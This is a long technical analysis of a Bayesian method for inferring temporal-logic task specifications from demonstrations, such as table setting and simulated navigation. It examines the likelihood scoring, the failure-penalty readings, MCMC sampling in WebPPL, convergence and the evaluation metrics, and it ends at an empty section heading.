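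Constraints that don't form a chain can also overlap. If one piece must precede each of seven others, the rule has seven constraints and a score factor of 2⁷ = 128. But the piece comes first in one eighth of all orders, so the correct factor is 8. Counting constraints gives the correct factor when the constraints involve separate pieces. For instance, "a before b" and "c before d" together allow a quarter of all orders, which matches the factor of 2² = 4 for two constraints.

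The false rule in the MAP formula for the table task is "fork before spoon". The true rules put no constraint on either piece, so the fork precedes the spoon in exactly half of the orders they allow, and a factor of two is correct. The false rule arises because the people who set the table did not choose their orders at random.

The score implicitly assumes that every clause has a 50% chance of being satisfied by accident, but the actual chance depends on the task and the length of the recording. This matters for the other two kinds of clause, which earn a factor of two regardless of length. Random movements are more likely to bring a wrist near the centrepiece in ten minutes than in ten seconds, so staying clear throughout a long demonstration is stronger evidence of a rule. Completing a subtask in a long demonstration is weaker evidence, because there are more chances to complete it by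 accident.

### Clauses with a false condition

A clause also counts as satisfied when its condition is false. For example, a demonstration without a dessert automatically satisfies the clause "if there is a dessert, the dessert spoon reaches its place". It gives no evidence about where the spoon should go, but the score still doubles. The prior odds in favour of including this clause are 4 to 1, and ten meals without a dessert raise the odds to 4,096 to 1.

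This can produce confidence in an ordering rule without evidence for one. Suppose the only subtasks are placing the fork and placing the dessert spoon, and three people set the table for a meal without dessert. "Dessert spoon before fork" holds because its condition is false. "Fork before dessert spoon" also holds, because the fork is placed and the dessert spoon never is. The three demonstrations multiply the score of each ordering by eight and leave the score of "no order" unchanged. The probability of "no order" therefore falls from 0.30 to 0.30/(0.30 + 8 × 0.70), or about 0.05. The method now assigns a probability of about 95% to the order mattering, although the demonstrations don't favor either order.

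Something similar can happen in the table study, where the required pieces differed from meal to meal. The published formulas count every clause in every demonstration. A simple correction would count an ordering constraint only in demonstrations where both subtasks' conditions are true, and a completion clause only where its own condition is true.

### A related estimator

In the journal version, Shah and colleagues connect their score to *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017). The estimator in that paper uses the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond what is known. The likelihood of a satisfying demonstration is proportional to the demonstrator's success rate divided by the success rate of an agent that acts at random. If the demonstrator almost always succeeds,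 and a random agent satisfies each of the N clauses independently with probability 1/2, the two rates are close to 1 and 1/2ᴺ. Their ratio is then about 2ᴺ, as Shah and colleagues claim, but ordering constraints generally don't meet the condition on the clauses.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues don't need this assumption, because they calculate the random agent's success rate from a model of how actions change the state. Two formulas that allow the same executions have the same success rate and therefore the same score. In their example, a robot in a grid world had to learn from five demonstrations that it must not recharge while wet. The search found exactly this rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds.

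The disadvantage is that someone has to supply the model, and the success rate can be very hard to calculate. In the grid world, the calculation took 0.4 seconds per formula on average, and the search needed it for 172 of the candidates. At that speed, calculating success rates for 10,000 formulas, the number of samples Shah and colleagues draw, could take over an hour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later used a compact encoding of the task's dynamics to reduce an algorithm's running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of an execution. The main argument for counting clauses is that it takes almost no time and requires no model.

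### Why the demonstrations have to vary

Under the complexity-based likelihood, repeated demonstrations favour the formula with the most clauses among those that all the demonstrations satisfy, which is usually the most restrictive one. Better counting would not remove this preference for restrictive rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when the same demonstrations satisfy a series of increasingly permissive specifications, their estimator also scores the most restrictive one highest.

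Shah and colleagues defend this preference by pointing out that a larger set of demonstrations is more likely to include one that breaks a false rule. The defence works if the demonstrators vary what they do. Suppose every meal requires all eight pieces, the only required order is dinner plate, then small plate, then bowl, and demonstrators choose at random among the orders this allows. Of the 28 pairs of pieces, 25 have no required order. After five demonstrations, an average of 3.3 of these 25 pairs would have appeared in the same order every time. The average would fall to 0.6 after ten demonstrations and 0.03 after twenty.

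Habits make this much slower. Only four of the 71 table-setting demonstrations broke "fork before spoon". A random sample of ten demonstrations has a 54% chance of including none of those four, and a sample of thirty still has a 10% chance. The prior provides little protection in such cases. Two satisfying demonstrations outweigh the penalty for adding this rule under the sets-of-chains prior (a factor of 0.39), and four outweigh it under the forests prior (0.10).

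If every demonstrator shares a habit, collecting more demonstrations from the same people only raises the probability that the method assigns to the false rule. To remove such a rule, someone has to set the table in the unusual order or tell the robot that this order is acceptable.

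## How a demonstration that breaks a rule is scored

Suppose someone finally puts the spoon down before the fork. This demonstration breaks every formula that contains "fork before spoon". In Tenenbaum's number game, a hypothesis that doesn't fit an example gets a probability of zero. Doing the same here would remove the false rule at once, but it would also remove a true rule the first time someone made a mistake. Since a formula's likelihood is the product of its scores on the demonstrations, later demonstrations could not make up for a zero.

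People and sensors both make errors. A rule of the form G τ has to hold in every frame of the recording, so a single false reading breaks it. If a motion-capture system wrongly recorded a wrist near the centrepiece in one frame out of 10,000, a recording of 3,000 frames would have a 26% chance of breaking "the wrists stay clear". An ordering constraint such as "plate before bowl" breaks if the system registers the bowl in its place for one frame before the plate is down. A single false reading is also enough to wrongly satisfy a completion clause.

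Shah and colleagues allow for noise by giving a demonstration that breaks a formula a failure score, ε, instead of zero. They keep this scoring in their 2020 paper on interactive training, where they also assume that everything the teacher demonstrates is acceptable, so a teacher's slip enters the data as a correct execution. Many other methods for extracting rules from recordings allow no exceptions. Texada, which finds temporal rules in software logs, reports only rules that every log satisfies. *Scalable Algorithms for Learning LTL Formulas* also presents its method for the strict case, in which all positive examples must satisfy the formula, but notes that the algorithm extends to noisy data if "almost all" replaces "all".

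### Two readings of ε

In all their tests, Shah and colleagues used the setting

ε = 4 × log 2 × (|T| + |Ω| + 0.5|Ω|(|Ω| − 1))

where |T| and |Ω| are the lengths of the two lists that the user supplies. The expression in brackets is the number of clauses in the longest possible formula, N_max: one for each member of T, one for completing each subtask, and one for each pair of subtasks. The stated aim was that one failure should cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations.

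In the likelihood equations, a demonstration multiplies the score of an N-clause formula by 2ᴺ if it satisfies the formula and by ε if it doesn't. Shah and colleagues' poster gives the ratio of the two factors as ε/2ᴺ. But the printed value of ε cannot be this factor in general. With two subtasks and no global clause, N_max is 3 and ε is 4 × 0.693 × 3, or about 8.3. Satisfying a three-clause formula multiplies its score by only 2³ = 8, so breaking the formula would raise its score slightly more than satisfying it. After three demonstrations of a followed by b, "both, b first", which all three break, would be 1.12 times as probable as "both, a first", which all three satisfy. The printed value is also impossible in the complexity-independent likelihood, because a satisfied formula's score there, 1 − ε, would be negative.

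The setting makes sense if ε is a penalty subtracted from the logarithm of the score. Each failure then multiplies the score by e^−ε, which is 2⁻¹² for two subtasks. Four demonstrations that satisfy the three-clause formula multiply its score by 2¹², so one failure cancels them exactly, as intended. WebPPL, the model's programming language, works with log probabilities, so the program may well have subtracted ε from the log score even though ε is a factor in the equations.

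| Task | N_max | Printed ε | Failure score if ε is a log penalty | Clauses needed for success to outscore failure if ε is the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two subtasks | 3 | 8.3 | 2⁻¹² | 4 (impossible) |
| Navigation with five threats and five waypoints | 20 | 55.5 | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 6 |
| Dinner table | 37 | 102.6 | 2⁻¹⁴⁸ | 7 |

A worked example in the journal version also supports the logarithmic reading. It has two subtasks and two acceptable demonstrations, one in each order. Shah and colleagues conclude that their sampler is very likely to reject a move from "both, in any order" to "both, a first". With a failure score of 2⁻¹², the likelihood of the ordered formula is 1/8,192 of the other's, so rejection is almost certain. With a failure score of 8.3, its likelihood would be about four times the other's, and the sampler would accept the move.

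### What one failure cancels

Even on the logarithmic reading, the setting has its intended effect only for the longest possible formula. A failure multiplies any formula's score by 2^(−4·N_max), while a success multiplies the score of a formula with N clauses by 2ᴺ, so one failure cancels 4·N_max/N successes. The true formula for the table task has 12 clauses: one for the wrists, eight for completing the placements and three for their order. One failure would cancel 148/12, or about 12.3, successes for this formula, and 148 for a formula with a single clause.

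The failure score can also be read as an assumption about how often people slip. The score for a success, 2ᴺ, is the probability of the demonstration under the formula divided by its probability if the person acted at random. Suppose a demonstrator breaks the rules with a small probability δ, and then chooses among the forbidden behaviors at random. The same ratio for a failing demonstration is then about δ. A score of 2⁻¹² therefore means one slip in 4,096 demonstrations, which is strict but conceivable. The table setting of 2⁻¹⁴⁸ means one slip in about 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ demonstrations, which leaves very little room for noise.

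### When the evidence adds a clause

Cancelling successes is not the same as losing to another formula. Bayes' theorem compares candidates, and the main competitor of a formula with a doubtful clause is the same formula without that clause. Shah and colleagues don't give a test for this comparison, but it follows from their scores. Take a formula with N clauses that all n demonstrations satisfy, and another clause that k of them break. The base-2 logarithms of the two likelihoods are:

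- without the clause: nN
- with the clause: (n − k)(N + 1) + k · log₂(failure score)

Ignoring the prior, the data favour adding the clause if the second number is greater than the first. If at least one demonstration breaks the clause, this simplifies to

(n − k)/k > N − log₂(failure score)

The left side is the number of successes per failure. Each success favors the longer formula by only a factor of two, since the shorter formula also gets credit for the other N clauses. A failure counts against the longer formula much more heavily, because that formula loses the credit for all N other clauses and also incurs the penalty.

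Suppose that a wrist strays too close to the centrepiece in one of 71 table-setting demonstrations, and that everything else is correct. On the logarithmic reading, the true formula has a likelihood of 2^(70 × 12 − 148) = 2⁶⁹², far above the empty formula's likelihood, which is always 1. But every demonstration satisfies the 11-clause formula that omits the wrist clause, so its likelihood is 2^(71 × 11) = 2⁷⁸¹, which is 2⁸⁹ times higher than the true formula's. The prior's four-to-one preference for including the wrist clause makes almost no difference. The likelihood favours including the clause only if it has more than 159 successes for each failure. With the sensor errors described earlier, which break the clause in 26% of recordings, it would have about three.

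A penalty that depended on formula length would be milder. If the failure score were 2⁻⁴ᴺ for a formula with N clauses, one failure would cancel exactly four successes for every formula, as Shah and colleagues intended. The true table formula would then have a failure score of 2⁻⁴⁸, and the wrist clause would need more than 11 + 48 = 59 successes per failure. The clause would be kept with one failure in 71 demonstrations, but not with two.

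One published result is hard to explain under this test. Adding a clause to the 12 true ones requires more than 160 successes per failure on the logarithmic reading, or more than 5.3 if the printed ε is itself the factor. "Fork before spoon" had 67 successes and four failures, or 16.75 per failure, so its inclusion in the MAP formula fits only if ε is the factor, whereas the worked example with two subtasks fits only the logarithmic reading. A failure score above about 1/27 would let the fork rule pass on the likelihood alone, but that is far more lenient than the stated aim.

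Ordering constraints often come in groups, because a formula has to list indirect orderings as well as direct ones. If the same k demonstrations break all of m additional clauses, or break any one of them, each success brings m doublings while each failure still costs the same. The threshold becomes

(n − k)/k > (N − log₂(failure score))/m

Suppose every meal needs all eight pieces, and people lay them in one fixed sequence but occasionally swap the first two. With sets of chains or forests, the most restrictive ordering that fits every demonstration puts seven pieces in a chain and leaves one of the first two free. This formula has 30 clauses, including those for the wrist and completion. A formula that requires the whole sequence has seven more, so it needs only (30 + 148)/7, or about 25.4, successes per failure. A habit that covers the whole sequence can therefore remain in the inferred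 rule despite exceptions that would remove a single habitual ordering.

Under the complexity-independent likelihood, one demonstration that breaks the longer formula multiplies its odds by ε/(1 − ε), and no number of later successes can restore them.

### A fourth demonstration in the reverse order

The two-subtask example shows how much depends on the reading of ε. Three people did a and then b, and a fourth now does b first. With the same priors as before and the complexity-based likelihood, the posterior probabilities are:

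| Formula | After three demonstrations, failure score 2⁻¹² | After the fourth, failure score 2⁻¹² | After the fourth, failure score 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, a first | 0.85 | under 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Both, b first | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.44 |
| Both, in any order | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| All others | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

With the logarithmic reading, the fourth demonstration nearly rules out "both, a first". The weight of that formula is now 0.224 × 2⁹ × 2⁻¹² = 0.028, and the weight of "both, in any order" is 0.192 × 2⁸ = 49.2, about 1,755 times as much. With the printed value as the factor, the most probable formula would be "both, b first", which three of the four people broke.

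The ordered formula can still recover on the logarithmic reading. By the stated aim, four successes are enough to cancel its one failure, and it has three so far. It needs 2 + 12 = 14 successes to match the likelihood of "both, in any order", and its slightly higher prior probability then puts it ahead. If a person does *a* first more than 14 times out of 15, the method will therefore eventually infer that this order is compulsory, even though the demonstrations include acceptable exceptions.

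### All or nothing

A failing demonstration receives the same score whether it breaks one clause or all of them. Someone who lays the whole table correctly but brushes past the centrepiece counts as much against the true formula as someone who puts nothing on the table. Equal scoring would be reasonable if people who broke one rule then acted at random, but they usually still follow the others.

It also means that once a demonstration has broken one clause of a formula, adding other clauses that it breaks does not lower the formula's score on that demonstration. Suppose the tracking fails in one recording, so that none of the pieces ever appears in its place. A formula with one completion clause already fails on this recording, and adding the other seven does not lower its score there. Each added clause still doubles the formula's score on every other recording. This helps when the clauses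 are true, but it would equally help clauses that describe mere habits, if the same person ignored all of them.

A graded score would treat each clause separately. Suppose, for example, that a demonstrator breaks each true rule independently with probability δ, and that each clause would hold by accident half the time. A satisfied clause then multiplies the score by 2(1 − δ), and a broken one by 2δ. With δ = 5%, these factors are 1.9 and 0.1. A clause then raises the likelihood if it has more than about 3.6 successes per failure, however many other clauses the formula contains. With one failure in 71 demonstrations, the wrist clause would easily exceed this ratio.

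In the two-subtask example, the four demonstrations would multiply the score of "a before b" by 1.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.69. The posterior probability would be 44% that a must come first and 55% that no order is required. Because three demonstrations did a first and one did b first, this uncertainty seems more sensible than near-certainty that the order is free. A graded score would also simplify the calculation, because the probability of each global and completion clause would no longer depend on the rest of the formula.

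However, such a score would treat related failures as independent. If someone puts the last of eight pieces down first, that one mistake breaks seven ordering constraints and leaves the other 21 intact. The seven factors of 0.1 divide the score by ten million, whereas the all-or-nothing score counts one failure. A score could avoid this problem by counting how many pieces someone would have to move within the sequence to repair it, which here is one. The Hamming distance that Fahim and colleagues use would suit sensor errors better. A trace could lose credit according to how many recorded truth values would have to change for it to satisfy the formula.

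A graded score would also accept more habits as rules. With δ = 5%, a clause that holds in 80% of demonstrations has four successes per failure, which is enough for it to be accepted. We can't tell from the traces alone whether the other 20% were mistakes or permitted alternatives, so the failure score has to balance the risk of losing a true rule against the risk of adding a false one. Shah and colleagues note, when defining their accuracy measures, that additional ordering constraints over-constrain the task but don't lead to incorrect behaviour. A robot that has lost a true rule, however, may break it. This is a reason to use a more lenient score than 2⁻¹⁴⁸, at which a single slip among 71 demonstrations would remove the wrist rule.

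## Sampling the posterior

Calculating the posterior exactly requires summing over all candidate formulas in Bayes' theorem. The table task has about 202 million candidates under the sets-of-chains prior, and a program would have to check each one against every demonstration. In the navigation tests, Shah and colleagues' program took about half a second per formula with 50 demonstrations. At that speed, the sum for the table task would take about three and a half years.

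Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the sum over all formulas that normalizes the posterior. It moves randomly from formula to formula, spending time at each in proportion to its posterior probability, so the share of steps spent at a formula estimates that probability. Each move compares two formulas by the ratio of their posterior probabilities, and the sum cancels because it is the same for both.

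### One Metropolis-Hastings step

Shah and colleagues use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which Metropolis and others published in 1953 and Hastings generalised in 1970. If the chain is currently at formula φ, one step works as follows:

1. Propose another formula φ′ at random. Let q(φ′ | φ) be the probability of proposing φ′ from φ.
2. Calculate the ratio r = [P(φ′ | D) · q(φ | φ′)] / [P(φ | D) · q(φ′ | φ)].
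3. Move to φ′ with probability min(1, r). Otherwise, stay at φ.
4. Add one to the count of the formula where the chain now is, even if it has not moved.

Suppose there are only two formulas, with posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and each step proposes the other one. The chain always accepts a move to the more probable formula and accepts the reverse move with probability 1/3. In the long run, the chain moves equally often in both directions, because 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 × 1.

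The q terms correct for proposals that favour some formulas over others. If every proposal is a fresh draw from the prior, then q(φ′ | φ) = P(φ′), and the priors cancel:

r = P(D | φ′) / P(D | φ)

The prior still influences the result, because formulas with a high prior probability come up as proposals more often.

The count in step 4 has to include the steps on which the chain stays at the same formula. The journal version says that "the frequency of the accepted samples" gives the estimate, which could suggest counting only the moves. Counting only the moves would underestimate the probability of the most probable formulas, since the chain rejects most proposals to leave them. WebPPL, the programming language that Shah and colleagues used, counts every step.

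### The published example

The journal version's example, which has two subtasks and one acceptable demonstration in each order, illustrates such a step. The chain is at "both, in any order", which has two clauses, and the proposal is "both, a first", which has three.

Both demonstrations satisfy the first formula, so its likelihood is 2² × 2² = 2⁴. The second formula scores 2³ on the demonstration that does *a* first and the failure score, 2⁻¹² on the logarithmic reading of ε, on the other, so its likelihood is 2⁻⁹. The ratio of the second likelihood to the first is 2⁻¹³, or 1/8,192. With proposals from the prior, this is also the probability of accepting a move from the first formula to the second.

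"Both, a first" has a prior probability of 0.224, so it would come up about 2,240 times in 10,000 proposals. A chain that started and stayed at "both, in any order" would accept it 0.27 times on average. This agrees with the exact posterior probability of "both, a first", which is about 0.013%.

### Two equations that overcount the prior

Shah and colleagues state that the proposals in this example come from the prior, but the acceptance rule they print uses the ratio of the posteriors:

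min(1, [P(φ₂) · P(D | φ₂)] / [P(φ₁) · P(D | φ₁)])

This rule would be correct if a move between any two formulas were equally likely to be proposed in either direction. When proposals are drawn from the prior, the prior counts twice, in the proposal and in the acceptance probability, so the chain would converge to a distribution proportional to P(φ)² · P(D | φ).

Counting the prior twice has little effect in the published example. The prior probability of "both, a first" is 0.35/0.30 times that of "both, in any order", so the acceptance probability becomes about 1/7,000 instead of 1/8,192. The error can be much larger for long sequences under the forests prior. With the prior counted once, two demonstrations of the same eight-step sequence are enough to make that sequence more probable than no order, but with the prior counted twice, it would take four.

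The journal version's likelihood equation, which includes an extra prior for each demonstration, has a similar problem. The extra prior is also in the 2021 preprint of the journal version, but not in the original paper by Shah and colleagues. Taken literally, the equation means that evidence could never outweigh a strong prior. Under the forests prior, each further demonstration of an eight-step sequence would make that sequence about 240 million times less probable relative to having no order at all.

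Both may be mistakes only in the write-up. Shah and colleagues sample with WebPPL, which calculates the acceptance probabilities itself, and they give the acceptance rule only in a brief illustration. But anyone who wrote a new sampler from the printed equations would get different posteriors.

### How WebPPL proposes a formula

WebPPL is a probabilistic programming language. The user writes a program that makes random choices and scores the results, and WebPPL estimates the distribution of the program's output. Here, the program draws a formula from the prior, checks it against the demonstrations, and returns it.

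WebPPL makes smaller changes than the published example suggests, which describes each proposal as a complete new formula. According to WebPPL's *Methods* page, the default for MCMC is single-site Metropolis-Hastings. Each step picks one random choice in the program, redraws it from its own distribution, and reruns the rest of the program, keeping the other choices where possible. To find the old values, WebPPL names every choice by its position in the program's execution, a technique from *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation* (Wingate, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2011).

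With two subtasks and the sets-of-chains prior, the program makes five choices. They might currently have these values:

| Random choice | Current value |
|---|---|
| Require a? | yes |
| Require b? | yes |
| Permutation | a, b |
| End the chain after the first subtask? | yes |
| End the chain after the second subtask? | no (has no effect) |

The result is "both, in any order", because a and b are in separate chains. To propose "both, a first", WebPPL must pick the fourth choice, which has probability 1/5, and draw "no", which has probability 0.7. Because the new value is drawn from the prior, its prior probability cancels, and the acceptance probability is again the likelihood ratio, 1/8,192.

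The permutation affects the proposal even though it does not appear in the current formula. If the permutation were b, a, the same redraw would propose "both, b first". WebPPL can redraw the permutation while the two subtasks are in separate chains, and it always accepts the new permutation because the formula and its score stay the same.

The forests program makes more draws when a subtask goes deeper into a tree, so one redraw can change both the number of choices the program makes and the probability of the retained choices. WebPPL accounts for both effects in the acceptance probability.

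### Settings and runtimes

Shah and colleagues used 10,000 samples with a burn-in of 100. The sampler discards these first 100 steps because they still depend on the formula where the chain started. The result is a categorical distribution, which lists the distinct formulas with a probability for each. A formula that accounts for 2,500 of 10,000 counted steps gets a probability of 25%, and a formula that the chain never visits gets zero.

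WebPPL can also run extra steps between samples to make successive samples less similar. It runs none by default, and Shah and colleagues don't mention changing this.

On a desktop computer with an Intel i7-7700 processor, the first two navigation scenarios took an average of 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50, or about two minutes per demonstration. The runtime also depends on the number of samples and the length of the demonstrations. In the 2018 paper, Shah and colleagues cite fixed runtimes as an advantage over exhaustive search, since the user chooses the number of samples in advance. But a fixed number of samples doesn't guarantee that the chain has reached the most probable formulas.

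### How the chain can get stuck

For the table task, 10,000 samples can cover at most 0.005% of the candidates under the sets-of-chains prior. That could be enough if the posterior is concentrated on a few formulas, but the Markov chain has difficulty moving between them. After 71 demonstrations, removing a clause that all of them satisfy divides the likelihood by 2⁷¹, or about 2.4 × 10²¹, so the chain will practically never do it, even when this is the only way to reach a better formula.

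Suppose a table needs a plate, a bowl, a fork and a spoon. In all ten demonstrations, the plate goes down before the bowl and the fork before the spoon, and no other ordering holds in all ten. Under the sets-of-chains prior, the exact posterior probability that both orderings are rules is 99.7%. The program can produce both together only if its permutation has the plate next to the bowl and the fork next to the spoon.

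Now suppose that the chain has reached the following arrangement, where the bars separate chains:

fork | plate, bowl | spoon

This includes "plate before bowl" but not "fork before spoon". Removing either bar creates a chain of three pieces, which contradicts some of the demonstrations. Redrawing the permutation doesn't help either, because the bars stay where they are and leave only one pair, in the middle. The practical solution is to separate the plate from the bowl first, which removes a clause and divides the likelihood by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

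If WebPPL makes three draws for the permutation, the program has 11 random choices. The chance of picking the right choice and drawing a new bar is 1/11 × 0.3 per step, and the chance of accepting the result is 1/1,024. Over 10,000 steps, the sampler would make this move about 0.27 times on average. With 50 demonstrations, it would practically never do so. The output would then give almost no probability to "fork before spoon", although its correct posterior probability is close to 1.

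WebPPL users have run into the same kind of problem. *Enumerate vs. MCMC in Infer* (Davis, 2020) describes a model with four possible answers. Exact enumeration gave them probabilities of about 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05, but MCMC put all the probability on one answer, which changed from run to run, even with 100,000 samples. A reply in the same discussion suggested that the model's random choices were strongly correlated, so changing any one alone produced a result the sampler would reject. Davis thought this was the likely cause. The course notes *Inference Algorithms* also warn that Metropolis-Hastings in WebPPL has difficulty with correlated parameters.

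The all-or-nothing failure score also makes the right rule hard to find, because a nearly right rule scores no better than a completely wrong one. Under the single-chain prior with eight subtasks, if all the demonstrations follow the same sequence, only one of the 40,320 possible orders fits. Every other order fails on all the demonstrations and gets the same score, whether it has two neighbouring subtasks swapped or the whole sequence reversed. The Markov chain therefore moves at random among the wrong orders until it happens to find the right one. Seven of the 16 random choices in this program determine the permutation, so 10,000 steps would include about 4,375 attempts to change it, giving at most about an 11% chance of finding the right order.

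This problem did not affect the published test with single chains, because its four waypoints have only 24 possible orders. The sets-of-chains prior is also much less vulnerable, because about one in 40 of the orderings it draws fits a given sequence of eight, and from there the sampler can often add constraints one at a time. Varied demonstrations also help, since a formula that fails on fewer of them scores higher.

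### Were the results checked for convergence?

Shah and colleagues don't report convergence checks, repeated chains, or the acceptance ratio in either the 2018 paper or the journal version. WebPPL can print this ratio, the share of proposals that the chain accepts, during sampling.

The most direct check of convergence would be to run several chains from different starting formulas. If one chain gives "fork before spoon" a probability of 95% and another gives it 2%, at least one of them has not converged. The standard R-hat statistic formalises this comparison by relating the variation between chains to that within them. It requires numerical values, so one could calculate it separately for each clause, coding each sample as 1 if it contains the clause and 0 otherwise.

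A second measure is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same precision as the correlated samples in the chain. GenJAX, another probabilistic programming system, includes a function to estimate it. However, a chain that never leaves one group of formulas can have a high effective sample size and still miss a better group.

The number of distinct formulas in the output isn't a reliable check either. Shah and colleagues observe that, with the complexity-based likelihood, this number falls as demonstrations are added. The exact posterior should become more concentrated, but a stuck chain would produce the same pattern.

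The MAP formula included "fork before spoon" under the forests prior but, according to the 2018 paper, not under the sets-of-chains prior, even though the forests prior penalises this rule more heavily. Poor convergence might also explain this difference, because a Markov chain may have stopped before reaching the best formula, but only repeated runs could confirm this.

### Checking the sampler by enumeration

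For smaller tasks, one can calculate the posterior exactly and compare it with the sampler's output. With five threats and five waypoints, there are 2⁵ × 2⁵ × 501 = 513,024 candidates under sets of chains and about 1.3 million under forests. WebPPL has a built-in enumeration method, and its default settings take into account whether a model is small enough to enumerate in reasonable time.

WebPPL enumerates executions of the program, and several executions can produce the same formula. Sets of chains for five waypoints have 5! permutations and 2⁵ combinations of chain endings, and there are 3,932,160 executions in total. Listing the formulas directly would be more efficient, but at the published speed of about half a second per formula with 50 demonstrations, evaluating all 513,024 formulas would still take more than three days.

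Checking each clause only once per demonstration would make this much faster. Every candidate is a conjunction of clauses from the same set of 30: five about threats, five about reaching waypoints, and 20 about order, since each of the ten pairs of waypoints can be ordered either way. Whether a demonstration satisfies a clause never changes, so the program can store the results as a row of bits for each demonstration and test a formula by looking up the bits for its clauses. For 50 demonstrations, filling in these rows takes 1,500 checks. Testing every formula on every demonstration would then take about 26 million lookups, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

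The same approach should work for the table task. The program would evaluate each of the 65 possible clauses on each of the 71 demonstrations, for 4,615 evaluations, and then make about 14 billion lookups to cover all the candidates under sets of chains. This would probably take minutes in a fast programming language. The sum that MCMC is meant to avoid is therefore manageable for the published tasks, provided the program doesn't re-evaluate the formulas from scratch. Exact enumeration would also remove any doubt about convergence.

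Larger tasks require sampling. With 12 subtasks, the forests prior allows 13¹¹ (about 1.8 trillion) orderings, not counting the other clauses.

### Better ways to move between formulas

Storing the clause results would also speed up the sampler, but it would not help a stuck chain. WebPPL's incremental Metropolis-Hastings has the same limitation, because it saves time by caching parts of the calculation but doesn't add larger moves.

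Sequential Monte Carlo, which WebPPL also offers, is more promising. It maintains a population of candidate formulas and could process the demonstrations one at a time. After each demonstration, it would copy the formulas that score well, drop those that score badly, and optionally apply Metropolis-Hastings steps to the rest. In the example with four pieces, separating the plate from the bowl lowers a formula's score by only a factor of two after the first demonstration, compared with 1,024 after the tenth. The population could therefore explore different arrangements before the peaks become too sharp.

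Another option is to design moves specifically for this set of formulas. *How to Write Markov Chain Monte Carlo Kernels* describes tools for building such moves in Gen, another probabilistic programming language. A useful move would join two pieces that are in separate chains, wherever they are in the permutation. For example, it could add "fork before spoon" to "plate before bowl" in one step.

A language model could also propose formulas by suggesting plausible rules from the names of the propositions. Metropolis-Hastings allows this as long as the program can calculate the q terms, which are the probabilities of proposing the new formula from the current one and the current one from the new. The program would also need to mix in ordinary proposals so that the chain could still reach rules the language model is unlikely to propose.

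## Tests in a simulated navigation task

Shah and colleagues programmed the rules of a simulated task so that they could measure how well the method recovers them. In the task, an agent moves around a flat map, visits waypoints and keeps away from threats. Each threat has a proposition that is true while the agent is at least a fixed distance away, and each waypoint has one that is true while the agent is within a fixed radius.

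Every demonstration has five threats, whose positions the simulation redraws at random. A threat can land so close to a waypoint that the agent cannot reach the waypoint safely. The waypoint's condition is then false, and the agent may skip it. The waypoints stay in the same place, at least in the first of the three scenarios:

| Scenario | Waypoints | Required order | Ordering constraints | Clauses in the true formula |
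|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Partial order | 5 | 1, 3, 5, with 2 and 4 free | 3 | 13 |
| No order | 5 | none | 0 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the agent has to avoid all five threats. The full-order scenario has four waypoints in the detailed descriptions in both papers, but five in the journal version's overview and the 2018 poster.

### Measuring similarity to the true rules

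Shah and colleagues compare an inferred formula with the true one by the Jaccard index, which is the number of clauses the two formulas share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

L(φ) = |true clauses ∩ inferred clauses| / |true clauses ∪ inferred clauses|

The index is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Shah and colleagues report its average over formulas, weighted by posterior probability, and its highest value among the five most probable formulas. The second number is optimistic because a robot with only the demonstrations cannot tell which of the five is best.

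Shah and colleagues plot their results and, in summary, claim a similarity of over 90%. On the poster, they add that this takes more than ten demonstrations. In the partial-order scenario, a formula with one missing clause scores 12/13, or 0.92, so a robot following a formula with over 90% similarity could still ignore one of the threats. A formula with every threat and waypoint but no ordering constraints scores 10/13, or 0.77.

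The index also compares the written form of formulas rather than their meaning. In the full-order scenario, the completion clauses for waypoints 1, 2 and 3 are redundant because each of these waypoints has to precede another. Omitting them lowers the score to 12/15 = 0.80 without changing the rule. Omitting one threat lowers the score only to 14/15 = 0.93, even though the rule then allows the agent to fly into it.

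### Comparing the two likelihoods

In the full-order scenario, Shah and colleagues ran the inference with the single-chain prior and each of the two likelihoods. The complexity-based likelihood, which rewards additional clauses, was better at recovering the complete rules. With it, the posterior also contained fewer distinct formulas as the number of demonstrations grew, which did not happen with the complexity-independent likelihood.

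Under the single-chain prior, every candidate fixes the order of all four waypoints. Once the demonstrations have ruled out the 23 wrong orders, the remaining candidates differ only in which of the five threat clauses and four completion clauses they include, so there are 2⁹ = 512. With the complexity-independent likelihood, each of the nine clauses keeps its prior probability of 0.8 in the exact posterior, however many demonstrations there are. With the complexity-based likelihood, the odds of including each clause start at 4 to 1 and double with every demonstration.

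| Likelihood | Demonstrations | Average similarity | Distinct formulas in 10,000 independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity-independent | any number | 0.88 | about 370 |
| Complexity-based | 5 | 0.995 | about 26 |
| Complexity-based | 10 | over 0.999 | about 9 |
| Complexity-based | 30 | over 0.999 | 1 |

A Markov chain would find somewhat fewer formulas than independent draws would. The axis of the published plot runs to 400 formulas, which fits this calculation.

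Shah and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the complexity-independent likelihood favouring simple, uninformative formulas with a high prior probability. With the published settings, however, simple formulas have a low prior probability. The most probable formula under the complexity-independent likelihood is the complete, correct one, at 0.8⁹ or about 13%, and the rest of the probability is spread over 511 formulas that lack one or more clauses. Both likelihoods should therefore produce the same MAP formula in this scenario, and the complexity-based one should only give that formula a higher posterior probability.

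The full-order scenario is also the easiest one for the complexity-based likelihood. This likelihood's main weakness is that it adds ordering constraints the task doesn't have, but a fully ordered task already has all the possible ones. In the journal version, Shah and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the size principle was key to inferring the correct rules. They don't report the same comparison for the partial-order and no-order scenarios, where the preference for restrictive formulas could lead to incorrect rules.

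### Results for the different priors

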